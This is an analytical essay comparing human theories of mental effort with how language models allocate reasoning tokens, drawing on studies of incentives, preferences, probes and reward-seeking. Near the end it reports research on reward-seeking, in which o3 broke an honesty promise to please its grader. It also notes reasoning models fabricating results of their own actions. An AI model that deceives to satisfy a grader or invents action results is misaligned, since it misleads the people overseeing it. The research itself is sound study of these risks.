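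Defenders of the opportunity-cost account have a good reply to the first objection. Kurzban and colleagues' theory concerns mental effort, while the objection's example of an absolute cost is climbing a hill. Physical effort can have an absolute cost even if the cost of thinking is relative. This reply gives up on explaining mental and physical effort with a single account. *When do we experience effort?* treats such an account as a requirement, but a comparison with language models doesn't need one.

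Defenders of the opportunity cost theory can also answer the television example. Watching television needs little mental control, and a teacher's rebuke, though a cost, isn't the lost value of using that control elsewhere. The example of the argument is harder to explain, because arguing demands attention and the person knows of better uses for it. A defender could say that the process behind the feeling assigns a higher value to winning than the person does on reflection. That may be true, but without a separate way to measure those values, the theory could explain any result.

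Both accounts predict that a tempting alternative can make it harder to start a task. *When do we experience effort?* accepts that a reader feels the pull of the television before settling into the book, and cites evidence that engaging with a goal suppresses alternatives. The accounts disagree about whether the resulting feeling represents a cost. For a language model, it is much easier to test whether alternatives change its behaviour than whether it has such a feeling.

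### What a model gives up by thinking

When a model answers a single question, its thinking doesn't keep it from doing anything else. A taxpayer who spends the evening on their return gives up whatever else they could have done that evening, but a model can spend 5,000 tokens on the same return while another copy handles the next request. The operator may lose the chance to use the hardware for another customer, and the user has to wait, but these losses, like the price per token, don't affect the model's reasoning unless something passes them on to the model. If demand at a data centre doubles in the afternoon, each token costs the operator more, but a model with the same prompt and settings will reason as it did in the morning.

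Reasoning can compete with the answer for tokens even within a single response. If a hard limit covers both, each token of reasoning leaves one fewer for the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out of tokens this way on Kaiser and colleagues' logic puzzles.

Competition is more common when a model works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools such as a file search. An agent may have to fit its work into a context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take into account at once. It may also have a token budget or a deadline, and each of these limits makes a different resource scarce.

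| Limit | What competes for it | What relieves the competition |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Instructions, files, tool results and the model's own reasoning | Summarising earlier text, or giving a subtask to a copy with its own window |
| Shared token budget | All subtasks, including those given to other copies | A larger budget |
| Deadline | Subtasks that have to run one after another | Running independent subtasks at the same time |

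The main difference from the human case is that an agent can often hand a subtask to a copy of itself. This can stop tasks from competing for a context window or for time. But copies that share a token budget still draw on the same total, so a shared budget is the closest match to the limited mental control in Kurzban and colleagues' theory.

### Dividing 10,000 tokens between two subtasks

Suppose an agent has 10,000 tokens for fixing a bug and writing a report. Each additional 2,000 tokens adds fewer points than the previous 2,000.

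| Block of 2,000 tokens | Gain on the bug | Gain on the report | Gain on the report if it is worth twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| Second | 24 | 16 | 32 |
| Third | 14 | 9 | 18 |
| Fourth | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Fifth | 5 | 3 | 6 |

The agent has enough tokens for five blocks, so it should take the five largest gains. With the original report, these are 40, 24 and 14 points on the bug and 30 and 16 on the report, for a total of 124. The agent should therefore spend 6,000 tokens on the bug and 4,000 on the report. A fourth block on the bug would add 8 points, but the report would lose its second block, worth 16. The opportunity cost of those 2,000 tokens is 16 points, or 0.008 points per token, even though no one charges the agent for them.

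If the report is worth twice as much, the third block of tokens still adds 14 points on the bug, but the same block would add 18 on the report, so the agent should now spend only 4,000 tokens on the bug. As with the taxpayer who has a better invitation, the prediction is that the agent should give up sooner even though the bug hasn't changed.

A budget of 20,000 tokens covers all ten blocks, so the agent should give the bug 10,000 tokens even if the value of the report doubles. The report's value should affect work on the bug only when the budget is too small for both tasks. An agent that had merely learned to work less on bugs whenever the prompt mentioned an important report would cut back under both budgets.

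Researchers should measure how the agent divides its tokens as well as its total score. If it ignored the new value and kept the old division, it would score 170 points instead of the best possible 174. A shift of 2,000 tokens would be much easier to detect in a noisy experiment than a difference of 4 points.

Researchers could also test for an opportunity cost by changing the order of the subtasks. An agent that fixes the bug first has to save tokens for the report. If it writes the report first and can't return to it, it no longer needs to save those tokens, so the report's value should stop affecting its work on the bug. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to give the agent the same number of tokens for the bug whatever the report was worth.

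### Scarcity or a reaction to text about limits

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reported in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was near the end of its context window. It did so even when it had plenty of room, because it underestimated how many tokens were left. Cognition found that the problem went away when it gave the model a million-token window but capped its use at 200,000 tokens.

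Developers observed this first-hand but did not test it in a controlled experiment, and newer models may behave differently. The observation does show that the apparent limit mattered more than the actual one. That alone doesn't make the behaviour a reflex, since a chess player whose clock wrongly showed ten seconds would also rush, and reasonably so. The observation doesn't establish whether the model was weighing different uses of its remaining tokens or had learned that text about a nearly full window usually comes before a hurried ending.

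Training can produce the second kind of behaviour. Aggarwal and Welleck's model learned to match a length stated in the prompt, even though each prompt contained only one maths question and the tokens had no other use. An agent that shortens its work after reading "2,000 tokens left" may also be responding to the stated limit without weighing other uses for the tokens.

To test whether an agent is responding to scarcity or just to the message about its limit, researchers could keep the message constant and vary how many tokens the remaining work needs. Suppose an agent reads that it has 5,000 tokens left. It has no reason to hurry if the last subtask takes 500, but it has a reason if two subtasks could each use 4,000. An agent responding to scarcity should cut back only in the second case, and should cut most where doing so hurts its results least. An agent reacting to the message itself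 would tend to cut back in both cases.

Researchers could also vary how the agent learns about the limit, either by stating it as a number of remaining file searches or by letting the agent discover it from earlier runs that ended abruptly. As controls, they could include a message about a different agent's budget, and they should set some limits higher than the work requires. Neither should affect the agent's behavior.

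Even an agent that passed all these tests might be using a rule it learned from similar tasks, much as chess players may reuse what they learned in games of a given length. Otto and Daw's third task suggests that people's responses to opportunity costs are also partly reflexive, so a reflex alone would not distinguish a model from people. The larger difference is that a person thinking hard could nearly always be using their mind for something else, while a model has a comparable choice only if its task and its limits create one.

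## Testing whether incentives change effort

On the motivational account, people think harder when success is worth more to them and when they expect thinking to help. The best-known formal version is the expected value of control, which Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen proposed in 2013. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* describes it as a theory of whether, where and how much people use control when habit alone wouldn't get them what they want. For a given situation,

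value of an effort level = Σ P(outcome | effort) × V(outcome) − C(effort)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes. P is the probability of an outcome at a given level of effort, V is what the outcome is worth to the person, and C is the cost of the effort. The person should choose the effort level with the highest total. The theory uses the same quantities as the stopping rule, but it also covers how hard someone concentrates during a fixed period.

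### A bigger refund

Suppose a taxpayer is working on a claim for a deduction, and measures both the refund and the unpleasantness of the work in points.

| Effort | Chance of success | Cost | Net value if the refund is worth 30 | If it is worth 60 | If it is worth 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0 | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| Light | 50% | 4 | 11 | 26 | 71 |
| Moderate | 70% | 12 | 9 | 30 | 93 |
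| Hard | 80% | 24 | 0 | 24 | 96 |

The best choice is light effort for a refund worth 30 points, moderate effort for 60 and hard effort for 150. Moderate effort is best for any refund between 40 and 120 points, so an experimenter who raised the refund from 50 to 100 would see no change in effort, even in someone who followed the theory exactly. Researchers therefore need to vary incentives widely to find out whether they matter.

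The theory also predicts that people put in less effort when it has less influence on the result. Suppose the tax office decides half of all claims by tossing a coin. Light effort still gives a 50% chance of success, but moderate effort now gives 60% instead of 70%. With a refund worth 60 points, light effort is worth 26 points and moderate effort 24, so the taxpayer should do less work for the same refund. *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation* (Frömer, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested both predictions. Participants used more cognitive control when it brought a larger reward and when it had more influence on whether they got it, and the two incentives had separate effects on their brain activity.

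### People who choose the harder task

Pay explains only part of human motivation. Some people consistently seek out and enjoy mental work more than others, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. In the second experiment of *Need for cognition moderates the relief of avoiding cognitive effort* (Gheza, Kool and Pourtois, 2023), 76 people repeatedly picked one of four doors, with a 50% chance of winning 5 cents. If they lost, they had to do mental arithmetic for another chance at the money, and they knew in advance whether it would be easy or hard. Participants responded more positively to a win when it spared them the hard arithmetic, but this effect was smaller in people with a high need for cognition.

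The relief may be partly about money. In an earlier version with 23 students, accuracy was 98% on the easy arithmetic and 87% on the hard, so winning also spared them a greater risk of earning nothing. Gheza and colleagues leave open whether need for cognition reduces the cost of effort or adds a benefit that offsets it. Either would increase the net value of hard work, so we may not be able to tell from a person's choices which explanation is right.

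Effort may also become valuable through experience. *Training Willpower* explains Robert Eisenberger's theory of learned industriousness, in which people and animals who are repeatedly rewarded after hard work come to find the effort itself rewarding. In early studies, rats and children worked harder and persisted longer on a task if they had previously been rewarded for a hard task instead of an easy one. *The pleasure of effort* describes more recent experiments that reward people for cardiovascular signs of effort, regardless of how well they perform. This helps rule out the possibility that participants have only learned that good performance is rewarded.

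*Breaking Procrastination Down* reports a less conclusive test. Participants who worked through subtasks and received rewards rated their effort as more enjoyable than a control group did (5.39 compared with 4.67, a little under half a standard deviation). But those who had subtasks without rewards averaged 4.90, which was not reliably different from either group, so the result doesn't establish that the rewards made the difference. The ratings also don't show whether participants would choose a harder task next time.

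People sometimes choose the harder task, which is part of what Inzlicht and colleagues call the effort paradox. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, Dreisbach and Jurczyk (2021) let 96 people switch freely between deciding whether a letter was nearer to A or Z and deciding whether a number was prime. The prime task took 192 milliseconds longer on average and had an error rate of 21.0%, compared with 9.5% for the letter task. Points depended on performance, so the prime task brought no bonus and made a mistake more likely.

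Participants chose the letter task more often, but some still switched to the prime task, especially when the reward had just risen. When the reward stayed high, they switched no more often than when it stayed low. The expected value of control doesn't easily explain this, because it depends on the size of the reward and not on whether the reward has just changed. Dreisbach and Jurczyk discuss one explanation, that an unexpected increase makes people more likely to switch tasks, whichever one they were doing.

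In *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models*, a quarter of participants kept choosing an effortful number-sorting task even when it brought no extra money. They said afterwards that the task was interesting, that they didn't want to sit and wait, or that they wanted to stay in practice. V therefore has to include motives like these as well as pay.

Training that favours long traces because they tend to precede right answers could produce behaviour that resembles learned industriousness, but habitually writing long traces is not evidence that the model values effort.

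### Motivation ratings and answer length

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models show similar patterns. Five models rated their motivation for about 1,300 tasks on a 100-point scale and, in separate sessions, chose between pairs of tasks. The ratings predicted the choices. When a model chose the same task in both of two trials, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the alternative.

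The motivation ratings were much weaker predictors of how much the models wrote. Their correlation with the number of tokens was 0.18 before the task and 0.30 afterwards, so they accounted for about 3% to 9% of the variation in length. The higher figure is difficult to interpret because the models could see their answers when they gave the later ratings. They may have reported high motivation because the answers were long.

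Differences between the tasks could explain even the correlation of 0.18. The models tended to give high ratings to coding tasks and low ratings to tasks such as counting from 1 to 1 billion, which they would probably refuse or cut short. So length could vary with the ratings even if motivation had no effect on it. A better test varies the incentive for the same task.

Nahum and colleagues tested this by adding short statements before the tasks. Statements that the work was futile or meaningless led to shorter answers, which another language model scored lower on quality and apparent effort. Encouraging statements raised the motivation ratings but had mixed effects on the work. The threat of losing money consistently led to longer answers, and for four of the five models it had stronger effects than the promise of a $1,000 reward.

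The futility prompt is a flawed test of motivation because it tells the model that "there is no point in trying hard", which the model could interpret as permission to do less. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were also old by the time the study appeared. None was a reasoning model, so the token counts measure the length of answers, not of reasoning traces.

Human writing seems to have strongly influenced the models' ratings. Nahum and colleagues asked 162 people to judge how motivating various tasks would be, either for a typical person or for an AI system. The models' ratings correlated more strongly with the judgements about people (0.47) than with those about AI (0.39). For example, the models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which participants expected of people but not of AI.

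### Offering models money

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested 23 more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, solving small sudokus and counting the zeros in a grid. They offered the models $0.50 for each correct answer in one prompt and told them there was no payment in another. Accuracy was 68.6% with the offer and 68.1% without it. The difference is about 18 answers in 3,680 and could easily be chance. When the prompt also described the model as a human participant, accuracy was 68.6% both with and without the offer.

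Belotti and colleagues go well beyond their evidence when they conclude that language models have "no effort margin to adjust" because each query triggers a fixed process. With DeepSeek's effort settings, changing a number in the prompt can make the same model write two or three times as much. Belotti and colleagues recorded token use but compared the payment conditions only on accuracy. They also set models with adjustable reasoning to high effort and limited the whole output to 2,048 tokens. The models already scored 100% on addition. These conditions left little room for payment to increase effort or for extra effort to improve scores.

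Larger offers haven't worked reliably either. In *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) offered five models, including the reasoning model o4-mini, tips of up to a trillion dollars, and also tried threats, such as threatening to punch the model. They tested the models on 198 science and 100 engineering questions. Tips and threats had no meaningful overall effect on accuracy.

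Meincke and colleagues emphasise that accuracy on individual questions rose by as much as 36 percentage points and fell by as much as 35, depending on the prompt. But they asked each question only 25 times per prompt. For a question that a model answers correctly half the time, the standard error of the difference between two prompts is about 14 points. With thousands of comparisons, chance alone would produce some very large differences.

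One prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy by nearly 10 points on the engineering questions. It told the model that it was an expert who needed money for its mother's cancer treatment and would receive $1 billion for doing the task fully. The prompt combined a role, an instruction and a reward, so we can't tell which helped. Another prompt, an email threatening to shut the model down, reduced accuracy because the Gemini models sometimes answered the email instead of the question.

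These null results are weak evidence that models don't respond to incentives. A model can't spend $0.50 and has little reason to expect the payment, so the offer may not make a right answer more valuable to it.

Payment can still affect token use if it goes to whoever sets the budget. In the theoretical model in *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), a contractor chooses how many tokens to buy, pays for them and keeps a share of the proceeds. The best number of tokens is calculated in the same way as the best length under a fixed price, except that only the contractor's share of the value counts. In the earlier example, with a right answer worth 1 and a price of 0.0001 per token, a contractor who keeps half the proceeds should buy about 1,100 tokens, and one who keeps everything should buy about 1,790. The larger share would make the language model reason for longer, even though its prompt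 doesn't mention the payment.

### One measurement of each block

A low score can come from a lack of ability or from a failure to use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

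(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Suppose random choices give an average height of 15 cm, and the model would reach 17 cm if it fully used its abilities but actually reaches 16.5 cm. It gains 1.5 cm over random choices out of a possible 2 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A model that is bad at measuring blocks can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring ability allows.

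To estimate what a model would score if it fully used its abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately. For the tower task, they asked the model to estimate the height of a single block from noisy measurements, which it could repeat without limit. They then simulated how tall a tower the model would build if its estimates were as accurate in the full task.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got readings of 10.17 cm and 10.29 cm for two of them. The typical error for blocks of that size is nearly 1 cm, so the readings didn't establish which was taller. The model wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it continued the task without taking any.

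Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Several reached it on a task that required only thinking, in which they divided blocks of known heights into two towers as equal in height as possible. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across tasks. This consistency is a little like the stable differences between people in need for cognition, though it could also come from differences in how developers trained the models.

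Everitt and colleagues also tested two prompts on Gemini 2.0 Flash in the tower task. Telling the model to "really go for it" improved its performance, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it worse. Even with encouragement, the model performed far below what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities. These results cover one model on one task, and all the models in the study date from early 2025 or before. The researchers also tried reasoning models but couldn't evaluate them systematically because they often made up the results of their own actions.

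A model may score low even if it values the goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep outputs short and finish promptly, which would discourage repeated measurements. In the stopping rule, the cause could be a high k instead of a low V.

### Value, instruction or imitation

A motivational prompt might make a right answer more valuable to the model. It might also act as an instruction to do more work, or lead the model to imitate how a motivated person would write. Recent experiments give some support to the last two explanations.

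In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, on four kinds of writing and translation. Other language models judged pairs of texts without being told which prompts had produced them. Texts written after a prompt urging the model to perform well won 76.8% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The urging also made essays about 17 words longer and technical incident reports about 66 words longer. The judges tended to pick longer texts, so length alone may explain some of the improvement.

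The exhortation asked for good work and also stressed that the competition was important, so it could have changed the value of success too. But tying success to outcomes that matched the models' stated preferences made no reliable difference. *Value Leakage* (2026), however, reports that models' persistence in one task depended on who would receive a donation.

Zhou and Ackerman also told a model that it was either "world-class" or "skilled" at the task and compared the texts it wrote. The "world-class" texts won 61.2% of the time, even though neither prompt asked for more work or offered a larger reward. Imitation is the most natural explanation, since a model that continues text about a world-class essayist should write a better essay.

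*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) shows how readily models can adopt human preferences. The researchers told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two currencies of equal value and said that people preferred one of them. The models then favoured that currency, and their preference switched when the researchers swapped which one people were said to prefer. The effect weakened when following it meant giving up more of the prize. This suggests that models can imitate human preferences and still respond to value, at least in the case of these older models.

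Belotti and colleagues found no difference in accuracy with and without pay, which simple imitation doesn't explain. People often work harder for money, so a model imitating a human participant should do better when offered pay. Imitation may affect a model's motivation ratings and choices more than how much work it does.

The wording of a prompt can also matter more than the situation it describes. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.6, on choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Telling the models they were under pressure multiplied the rate at which they discounted later rewards by 2.8. Putting them in a difficult situation without mentioning pressure multiplied it by only 1.4, and this effect disappeared after the researchers removed sets of answers that gave the same letter every time. The experiment measured patience,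 not effort, but researchers could use the same design to compare a prompt that calls a problem important with one that assigns it more points.

Models may need training before a stated number of points affects their reasoning. *e1* (2025) describes training a model with prompts that expressed effort as 1 to 5 points. With a small length penalty in training, changing the points had no effect on token count or accuracy. With a penalty ten times as large, the model seemed to respond to the points.

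Three comparisons would help separate the explanations. Each keeps the problem the same and measures both accuracy and the length of the reasoning trace.

| Comparison | If the model weighs value | If it follows instructions | If it imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for a right answer, or the same points decided by a coin toss | Longer traces when the answer matters | Little difference, since neither prompt asks for more work | Longer traces when the answer matters |
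| More points for a right answer, or a request for careful work with no extra points | Longer traces for more points | Longer traces for the request | Could be longer for either |
| A report that people work harder for points, or that they work less hard | Little difference | Little difference | Traces follow the report |

The coin toss applies Frömer and colleagues' idea to models. It is better than a futility prompt because it makes effort useless without telling the model to stop trying. The last comparison tests whether the model is responding to value or only imitating people. A model that only imitates people should write less when it reads that people work less hard for points.

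The experiment should use reasoning models at a middle effort setting, problems on which longer reasoning is known to help, and a token limit well above what the models normally write. As in the taxpayer example, a small increase in reward might change nothing, so the points should vary at least tenfold. The model should also be able to use the points within the task. For example, an agent working through a series of problems could exchange them for extra file searches on later problems.

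## Judging whether token spending reveals a model's goals

If a larger reward makes a system think for longer, people might infer what it values from how long it thinks. For example, if a reasoning model writes 1,790 tokens when it checks a charity's accounts and 1,100 when it checks a casino's, they might conclude that it cares more about the charity.

A person's effort reveals their goals most reliably when they do the same kind of work for different ends. A taxpayer might check their own return three times and a neighbour's once. Their skill and dislike of arithmetic are the same for both returns, so the difference probably comes from how much they care about each result. They also have only one evening, so each extra check of their own return leaves less time for the neighbour's.

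The inference is much weaker when comparing different kinds of work. A student might spend ten hours on a history essay and two on maths problems because they love history, because they write slowly, or because the essay counts for more of the grade. An employee who stays late to finish a dull report mostly reveals what their manager wants. How much one person minds effort may also vary, since Mækelæ and colleagues found almost no relation between different measures of it.

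A model is usually more like the student or the employee than the taxpayer. If it checks the two sets of accounts in separate conversations, writing more about the charity's doesn't leave it fewer tokens for the casino's. The developer also chose the pressure to write fewer tokens, and may have made it stronger for some kinds of work than for others.

### Three explanations for the same two traces

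In the worked example with a fixed price per token, the best length was 1000 × ln(0.0006 × V/λ), where V is the value of a right answer and λ is the price of a token. An observer who knows how the chance of success grows with length can turn this around:

V/λ = exp(L/1000) / 0.0006

This gives a ratio of V to λ of about 10,000 for the charity's accounts and 5,000 for the casino's. If λ, the penalty per token, is the same for both, the model values a right answer about the charity twice as much. But we can infer only this ratio from the traces' lengths, so at least three explanations fit.

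| Explanation | Value, charity | Token price, charity | Value, casino | Token price, casino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The charity matters more | 2 | 0.0002 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Both matter equally | 1 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| The casino matters more | 1 | 0.0001 | 3 | 0.0006 |

Collecting more traces won't help distinguish the rows, because they all predict the same lengths and accuracy (80% for the charity and 70% for the casino). Uneven penalties are also plausible, since Mellum2's penalty exempted some maths and reasoning responses and Kimi k1.5's penalty per token varied between questions.

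Differences in expected progress also make token spending hard to interpret. If both kinds of accounts have the same value and token price, but the chance of success approaches its limit about 2.4 times as fast for the casino's, the best length for the casino's accounts is also 1,100 tokens. Accuracy does help here, because the model would be right on 86% of the casino's accounts instead of 70%.

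Slower progress can raise or lower the number of tokens justified. With V/λ at 10,000, a problem justifies about 2,200 tokens if progress is half as fast, but only about 910 if it is one-fifth as fast. An observer could mistake the lower count for a lack of interest. Padding a response with 690 tokens of copied figures would also make it look as though the value had doubled.

A good test therefore changes what is at stake while keeping the task, the model and the token price the same.

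### Essays for giant pandas

Zhou and Ackerman came close to this design. They had each of seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different animals or adopting different policies, and fitted a ranking to its choices. The rankings predicted about 94% of the choices that weren't used to fit them, so the models chose consistently.

The models then wrote essays and other texts for an imaginary competition. In one example from *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an online post about the study, the model argues for replacing street parking with bike lanes. If its essay wins, a sponsor will fund conservation work that saves 60 giant pandas. A matching prompt offered an outcome from the bottom third of the same model's ranking instead of the top third.

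Across 8,400 pairs of texts, the text written for the outcome the model preferred won 51.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect, whereas urging the models to perform well made a reliable difference in 25 of them. Even at the top of the interval, a preferred outcome moves the win rate only 3.6 percentage points above chance, compared with 26.8 for urging. Small stakes don't explain the result, because the win rate didn't rise with the gap between the two outcomes in the model's ranking, and the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a prompt with no outcome.

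The results for text length are slightly less clear. Essays for preferred outcomes were 0.3 words longer on average, which is well within chance, but grant abstracts were 4.7 words longer, about a third of the 14.4 words that urging added. Grant abstracts also had the highest win rate of the four tasks, at 53.8%. Zhou and Ackerman compared many features of the texts, and the length difference for abstracts wasn't significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons, so it justifies little more than repeating the test with more abstracts.

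Models did write worse texts when the stated outcome was harmful. After the researchers removed refusals, texts written to win funding for something like bioweapons research beat texts with no stated outcome only 40.5% of the time. This may show that the models are averse to such outcomes. But the researchers chose these outcomes because training had probably taught models to avoid them, so the lower quality could also be a milder form of trained refusal.

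These experiments measured finished texts, not reasoning traces, and most ran with reasoning turned off. Allowing the models to reason before writing essays didn't change the result, so it wasn't simply due to the models having no chance to consider the prize. But a model could reason for longer about a preferred outcome without writing an essay that the judges liked better, and the win rates would not show that extra reasoning.

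### Objections to the essay experiment

One reader of the post suggested that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. A model that doubts the sponsor exists has little reason to write a better essay for the pandas, however much it values them. The post's author replied that harmful outcomes presented in the same kind of prompt did change the models' work, and that the models' reasoning showed belief in the scenario much more often than suspicion.

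The models' reasoning is better evidence that they believed in the prize than their results on the harmful prompts are. A model might do worse work after reading about bioweapons even if it treated the competition as fiction, because the words alone can trigger behavior it learned in training. The results on the harmful prompts therefore show only that the models processed the description of the prize.

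Another reader proposed a more realistic prompt, in which a student needs help with a class that leads to a career in saving pandas. As the reader recognised, this changes the question, because what is at stake is now one person's career, and help with one class contributes only a little to it. A more believable prompt may therefore have a smaller V in the stopping rule.

Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test people. We don't know whether people would write a noticeably better essay about bike lanes for a charity in the top third of their own ranking than for one in the bottom third. If they wouldn't, the models' results would contrast less with human motivation than they seem to. The post's author agreed that human baselines would be useful.

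The models were capable of writing better, because urging them improved on the texts from the starting prompt, although the preferred outcomes did not. But training may have taught models to produce work of a steady quality whatever is at stake, which would break an earlier link between preference and effort. Researchers could check this by running the test on models trained only to predict text, though such models may not follow the instructions well enough.

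Readers also cited a study by Nahum and colleagues, in which models tended to choose the tasks they had rated as motivating and did better on them. The post's author replied that those ratings compare different tasks and may partly be predictions of how well the model will do. If so, the ratings could correlate with performance even if preference doesn't affect effort.

### Preferences in advice and in test scores

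In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute compared effort with behaviour that takes no extra effort. They tested five leading models, which they don't identify. Each model compared 72 potential donation recipients in pairs and separately ranked 36 of them from most to least preferred. The two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

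The models then advised a user on which of two recipients to support, and their advice closely followed their own preferences (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98). This close match is less surprising than it looks, because asking which charity a user should support is close to asking which one the model prefers. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which Slama and colleagues note may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. When the researchers removed the wording that discouraged refusals, the models also refused more often to advise on recipients they liked less.

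The researchers tested performance by telling the models that a user was in a quiz and would donate the winnings to a named recipient. Each question required a yes or no answer about a short passage. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no reliable relationship between preference and accuracy. For the model with the clearest effect, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

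Slama and colleagues found no effect of preference in any model on longer tasks, which comprised 53 general assistant tasks and 16 hacking challenges. They tested each task with the model's five most and five least preferred recipients. They warn that this part of the study was too small to detect a slight effect.

Slama and colleagues also suggest that training to be helpful may outweigh other preferences. In the worked example, if a right answer is already worth 1 to the model and a favourite charity adds 0.02, the best length grows by only 20 tokens, and accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. A real preference could therefore have almost no effect on how many tokens the model uses, so token counts would be a poor way to look for it. The other explanation they suggest is that the preferences are learned associations with little influence on behaviour. Their results fit both explanations.

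The study kept reasoning to a minimum, so it can't show how preferences affect the length of a trace. Refusals like the ones it recorded can also distort measurements of that length. Suppose a model refuses 10% of requests that benefit a disliked recipient, using 50 tokens each time, and writes 1,000 tokens for everything else. Its average for that recipient is 905 tokens, even though its completed attempts are as long as usual. Researchers should report refusals separately from the length of completed attempts.

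With the essay experiment, these results are good evidence that a model's stated preferences don't reliably affect how well it works, at least on the tasks tested so far. They don't show that outcomes never matter, and the effect on persistence in *Value Leakage* suggests that whether they matter depends on the task or the model.

### Looking for value inside the model

Another approach is to look for V directly instead of inferring it from behaviour. An experiment on Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, searched for an internal state that represents how strongly the model prefers a task and influences its choices. The model chose between two tasks at a time, drawn from a set of 10,000, and the experimenters used these choices to score each task. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts a property from a model's internal activity, to predict a task's score from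 the activity while the model read that task alone.

The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the scores of new tasks, and 0.82 for tasks on topics absent from its training. But the probe may have detected a task's topic rather than how much the model valued it. If the model likes maths, a probe that recognises maths will predict its choices. A small language model that represented only the tasks' text reached a correlation of 0.35 on new topics, but a reader objected that this comparison was too easy. A larger model of the same type then did almost as well as Gemma before its training as an assistant, so more of the signal may come from topic than the first comparison suggested.

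Changing the model's preferences gives better evidence. When a system prompt gave the model a new like or dislike, such as for cheese or gardening, the probe's scores for related tasks moved closely in line with the model's choices (a correlation of 0.95). But the probe failed when the model played a sadist, whose preferences were largely the reverse of the default ones. This suggests that the probe had learned the preferences of only some of the characters the model can play. What a token count reveals about a model's goals may likewise depend on which character the prompt has the model play.

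When researchers added the probe's direction to the model's activity while it read one task and subtracted it while it read the other, the probability of choosing the first task shifted by about 17%. A random direction had almost no effect. The model's choices already varied on the pairs tested, so the result shows that the probe's direction has a modest influence on choice.

None of this involved effort. A next step would be to strengthen the same direction in a reasoning model while it works on a fixed problem. If the direction represents V in the stopping rule, the trace should get longer when more thinking would help, and accuracy should rise. If only the model's choices between tasks change, it would have a preference that doesn't determine how hard it works on them.

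The probe's scores would probably correlate positively with trace lengths even if value had no influence on length, so a simple correlation would be a poor test of that influence. Gemma strongly preferred maths and avoided harmful requests, and reasoning models tend to write long traces for maths and short refusals to harmful requests.

### Could a length penalty become a goal?

So far, λ has been an external pressure, while V has been part of the model's own objective. Training could make that distinction less clear. A model trained under a length penalty might write short traces out of habit, because it is trying to satisfy whatever grades it, or because it has come to pursue brevity for its own sake. All three would produce the same short traces in training.

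Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied the second possibility in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. They train two copies of one model on invented documents. The first copy's documents state that the grader rewards one thing and the developer's leadership wants another, and the second copy's documents state the opposite. If the copies then behave differently, the cause must be what they learned about the preferences of the grader and the leadership.

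They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that targeted only capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

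This is strong evidence that training can make a model's behaviour depend on its beliefs about grading, but it is unclear how general the effect is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find it. Højmark and colleagues stress that a model may be reward-seeking on one kind of task and not on another.

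Token spending is weaker evidence of a model's goals if the model seeks reward. Such a model would write a long trace about the charity's accounts if it believed that graders checked charities' accounts carefully, so its spending would reveal its beliefs about graders. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers models that want approval, whether as an end in itself or as a means to something else. Their tests covered honesty and coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, so they don't show that any model shortens its reasoning to please a grader.

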